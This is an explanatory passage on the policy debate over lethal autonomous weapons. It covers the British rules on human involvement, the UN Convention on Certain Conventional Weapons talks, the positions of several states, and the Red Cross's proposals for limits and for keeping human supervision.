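British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervision in real time or limits that people set before use. Britain is now debating whether to reduce the human role in selecting targets. The 2022 wording may already allow a weapon to choose targets within preset limits, so the change could affect practice more than principle. Much would depend on whether the person's choice was replaced by limits on area and time, or only by limits on the type of target, which are less reliable.

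Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal group of government experts since 2017. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and give operators appropriate training. In September 2026 it adopted a set of elements for a future instrument. In November the convention's review conference gave the group two more years to develop that instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

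The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and opposes new binding rules. The United States does not support a ban either, and argues that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. It has preferred a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

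The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has made the proposal that deals most directly with unfamiliar situations. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and banning the use of autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, time, area and scale, and restrictions on use where civilians are present. It also proposed that a person supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

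It is hard to decide how much users must be able to predict. On a strict reading, the ban could cover almost any learned classifier in an open environment, since nobody can list every object it will mislabel. On a looser reading, users would need to predict only the weapon's overall effects, and tight limits on its use could make that possible even when its individual decisions are uncertain. A gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a warship might be allowed far from shipping lanes but not near a busy airport, even with an alert operator at the console.
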